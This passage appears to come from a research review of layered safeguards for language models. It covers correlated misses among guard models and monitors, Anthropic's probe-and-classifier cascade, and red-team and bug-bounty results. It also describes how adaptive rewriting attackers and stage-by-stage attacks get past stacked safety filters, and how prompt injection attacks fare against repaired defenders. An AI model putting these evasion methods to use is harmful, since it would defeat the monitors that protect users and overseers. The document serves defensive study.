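The joint miss formula applies only to prompt-level co-failure. *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, the earlier version of the paper, measured co-vulnerability but described the safeguards as failing on the same inputs. Yang and Karne both cite that version. The current version corrects the description and adds a comparison that changes the conclusion.

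For the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, the co-vulnerability correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack three times with no safeguard present, and the tasks that succeeded in those runs had an average correlation of 0.62. The highest correlation between safeguards exceeded that average by only 0.026, while the three correlations between unguarded runs differed by up to 0.094. The experiment therefore couldn't distinguish any of these pairs from two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model, so the correlations aren't strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

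The likely reason is that some tasks are easier to get help with than others. Suppose an attack always succeeds on 70 tasks and always fails on the other 30. The failures of two safeguards that do nothing will then have a correlation of 1, even though the safeguards have no flaw in common. When Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for the difficulty of each task, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The safeguards may still share weaknesses, but a correlation of about 0.6 under attack is not good evidence that they do.

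A simpler problem is that a stack of seven safeguards can depend on one of them for nearly all its blocking. Every safeguard received the same 800 attack prompts, and the guard model blocked 786. The improbable-text filter and one of the probes blocked none, so their failures matched perfectly. Two others blocked only 7 and 30.

The assembled stack performed worse under attack than the separate tests predicted. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards let the attacker succeed on 57% of tasks, compared with a prediction of 47%. The best of the six let through 65% alone, so adding the other five reduced the attacker's success rate by only about 7 percentage points. With the guard included, the attacker succeeded on 2% of tasks, compared with 3% for the guard alone, a difference too small to mean much.

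The stack also refused most harmless prompts. Vicuna with no safeguards refused 8 of 100. Combining the separate safeguards' refusals predicted 60, but the assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The formulas for combining layers assume that every layer receives the same input. In this stack, the system prompt and the scrambling wrapper changed the model's input, so the layers interacted.

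The guard model's strength depended heavily on the attack. The first attacker assembled prompts from stock sentences, and 3% of its attempts got past the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed then used a language model that rewrote each request based on the reply. This second attacker got past the guard 19% of the time, despite trying only about a thirtieth as many prompts. The guard flagged the stock material as a jailbreak attempt, but the language model could rewrite the request to look harmless.

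The rewriting attacker succeeded on 19% of tasks with the guard in place and on only 22% against the unprotected model, so the guard seems to have stopped very little of what would have worked. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate searches. Still, a developer who tested only the first attacker would have concluded that the guard was nearly sufficient.

### Stacking within a fixed false alarm budget

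Karne tested stacks without an attacker, using the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the best of the 21 possible pairs of the study's seven monitors reduced missed requests from 153 to 108. But that pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. When Karne loosened gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold until it flagged the same share, it missed 116 on its own, so most of the pair's apparent benefit came from allowing more false alarms.

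Karne then held every pair to 1% in total. Among pairs that flagged a request when either monitor did, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard did best, missing 163. gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed fewer, though Karne gives two figures for it, 153 and 162. Stacking all seven monitors was worse than the best pair, missing 184.

The tighter thresholds hurt the pairs more than correlated misses did. When Karne cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.5%, WildGuard's misses rose from 177 to 221 and gpt-oss-safeguard's from 162 to 238. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than independence would predict, but often not many more. Even if its monitors' misses had been independent, the best pair would have been expected to miss 149 requests, barely fewer than the single monitor. All seven monitors also share a weakness on blunt requests, so each one starts with a high miss rate on them.

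Averaging the two monitors' rankings worked better for this pair, reducing the misses to 133. An average can flag a request that both monitors rank as moderately suspicious and pass one that only a single monitor ranks as suspicious. But averaging beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs. Pairs that included Llama Guard 3 did especially badly, because its poor rankings made the average worse than the better monitor's own rankings.

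### A cheap screen followed by a stronger judge

In a classifier cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and sends suspicious cases to one that uses more, which makes the decision. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system for recognising objects in images, which quickly rejected most of each picture and saved its computation for the difficult parts.

In a two-stage cascade, a harmless request is blocked only if both stages flag it, so false alarms from the first stage, the screen, do little harm. But a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. If the screen catches 99% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 95% of those, total recall is about 94%. Developers therefore set a loose threshold for the screen, so that it misses few harmful exchanges.

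Anthropic's production system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, is a cascade of this kind for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. An activation probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing its answer.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 judges the exchange too. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores, expressed as log-odds, as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

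Suppose the probe gives an exchange +2, marking it as suspicious, and the classifier gives it −4, marking it as benign. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the classifier's score outweighs the probe's. Because the probe still counts in the final decision, the last stage is a small ensemble as well as a second opinion.

Anthropic had reason to expect that adding the probe to the Haiku classifier would help. On a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's scores than a second text classifier's were. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and it used less compute.

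The system used about one-fortieth of the computation of Anthropic's earlier single exchange classifier. An intermediate version, also with two stages, had already cut computation by a factor of 5.4, partly through more efficient software. It ran a small language model on all traffic and a larger model, which needs three times as much computation, on about 10%. That takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the computation needed to run the larger model on everything. The probe uses almost no computation, so running the larger model on 5.5% of traffic takes about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much as the intermediate version.

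The production system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, slightly above the intermediate version's 0.036%. The probe greatly reduced the compute the system needed but did not lower its flag rate.

Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break the production system over about 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. The intermediate version had five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 1.7 on average, and would reveal one or none about half the time by chance. The result is therefore good evidence that the cheaper production system was still hard to break, but weak evidence that it was stronger than the intermediate version.

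Nobody in the intermediate version's bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, but outside experts did, which also shows how much a clean result depends on who does the testing.

### What can act after a miss

A request that gets past every live safeguard can still be caught later. Offline review can use slower models and a longer account history, and because it doesn't interrupt users, it can produce many more false alarms than would be acceptable in a live filter. It can lead to a ban before the user gets another answer, but it can't take back answers already given. Suppose a project needs ten harmful answers and review has a 20% chance of catching the user after each. The user must escape review nine times to get all ten, and the chance of that is 0.8⁹, or about 13%, but review doesn't lower the chance of getting a single answer.

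That calculation is the main argument for review and bans, because published measurements of how much misuse they prevent are hard to find. It also assumes that a banned user can't open another account.

There is more evidence about retraining on new attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor uses to update a small guard model. Staff collect new jailbreak techniques, and the system searches live traffic for clusters of conversations unlike anything in the training data. Once staff confirm a threat, language models write about 4,000 new training examples, half of them harmless but similar in style or subject. The system then removes bad examples and retrains the guard, concentrating on the kinds of examples it gets wrong.

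An update took 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. These are the company's own figures, and they measure whether the updated guard was good enough to deploy, not how many attackers it stopped. The system needs at least 30 examples of a threat before it starts, so an attack could be in use for some time before then.

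*What Victims Take Away* (2026) provides better evidence that repairs work. It studied players who attacked one another's AI systems with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model reads. After a successful attack, further attacks of the same family against that defender succeeded 52% of the time until the defender changed something and 22% of the time afterwards. Against other defenders, the same families succeeded 25% of the time before that change and 26% after it. Attacks didn't become weaker in general, so the repairs probably caused the drop.

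After the repairs, these defenders did about as well as everyone else, which suggests that the repairs removed a particular weakness but did not make the systems unusually strong. Defenders who changed nothing after a breach kept losing to the same family of attacks 55% of the time. Prompt injection is a different problem from judging intent, but the delay between a breach and a repair matters in both.

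### Which differences between layers help

A second layer tends to add little if it reads the same text as the first and learned from similar examples. Yang found this for AI judges, including those from different companies, and Anthropic saw only modest gains from combining two text classifiers. A classifier from a different supplier, or of a different size, still has the same information to judge from.

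Reading activations instead of text has given mixed results. Anthropic's probe added useful information, but no pair containing one of Karne's probes beat the best text guard within the same limit on false alarms. Karne's probes were trained on 3,000 general prompts and judged only the request, while Anthropic's was trained on a large dataset about one group of dangers and judged the answer too.

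Alfano and colleagues had similar success with their cybersecurity probe. They replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had developed against their model. An estimated 8.3% of the attacks succeeded against the model alone, and only 0.6% both succeeded and were still undetected by the probe at the end of the answer. The probe thus caught about 93% of the attacks that got past the model's refusals, whereas Karne's caught just over a fifth of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. The attackers couldn't adapt to the probe, and it may have flagged some attacks only late in the answer. Even so, the contrast suggests that a probe's training data and access to the answer matter more than the use of activations itself.

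The most promising way to make layers differ is to have each use different evidence. A request, an answer, a command and an account's history can each reveal something the others don't, and an attacker who rewords the request changes only one of them. The results for Anthropic's exchange classifier and Yang's rules are consistent with this explanation, but neither study isolated the effect of using different evidence. No experiment covered here measured how often, for example, a request classifier and an account monitor both miss the same determined attacker.

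Each layer also has to be strong enough to catch some harmful requests. Four of Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards hardly changed the outcome on attack prompts, so it made little difference which mechanisms they used. A developer choosing a new layer should test it on the harmful requests that the current stack lets through, at a false positive rate that is acceptable for the whole stack.

Attackers can undo some of the benefit of even well-chosen layers by defeating them one at a time. Suppose two independent layers each pass one rewording in ten. An attacker who learns only whether the whole stack blocked a request needs about 100 attempts on average. If the attacker can see which layer blocked it, and can keep the wording that passed one layer while working on the other, about 20 may be enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite an attack by McKenzie and colleagues (2026) that defeated a safeguard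 pipeline stage by stage in this way. Operators can make such attacks harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocks the request, but honest users then learn less about why they were blocked.
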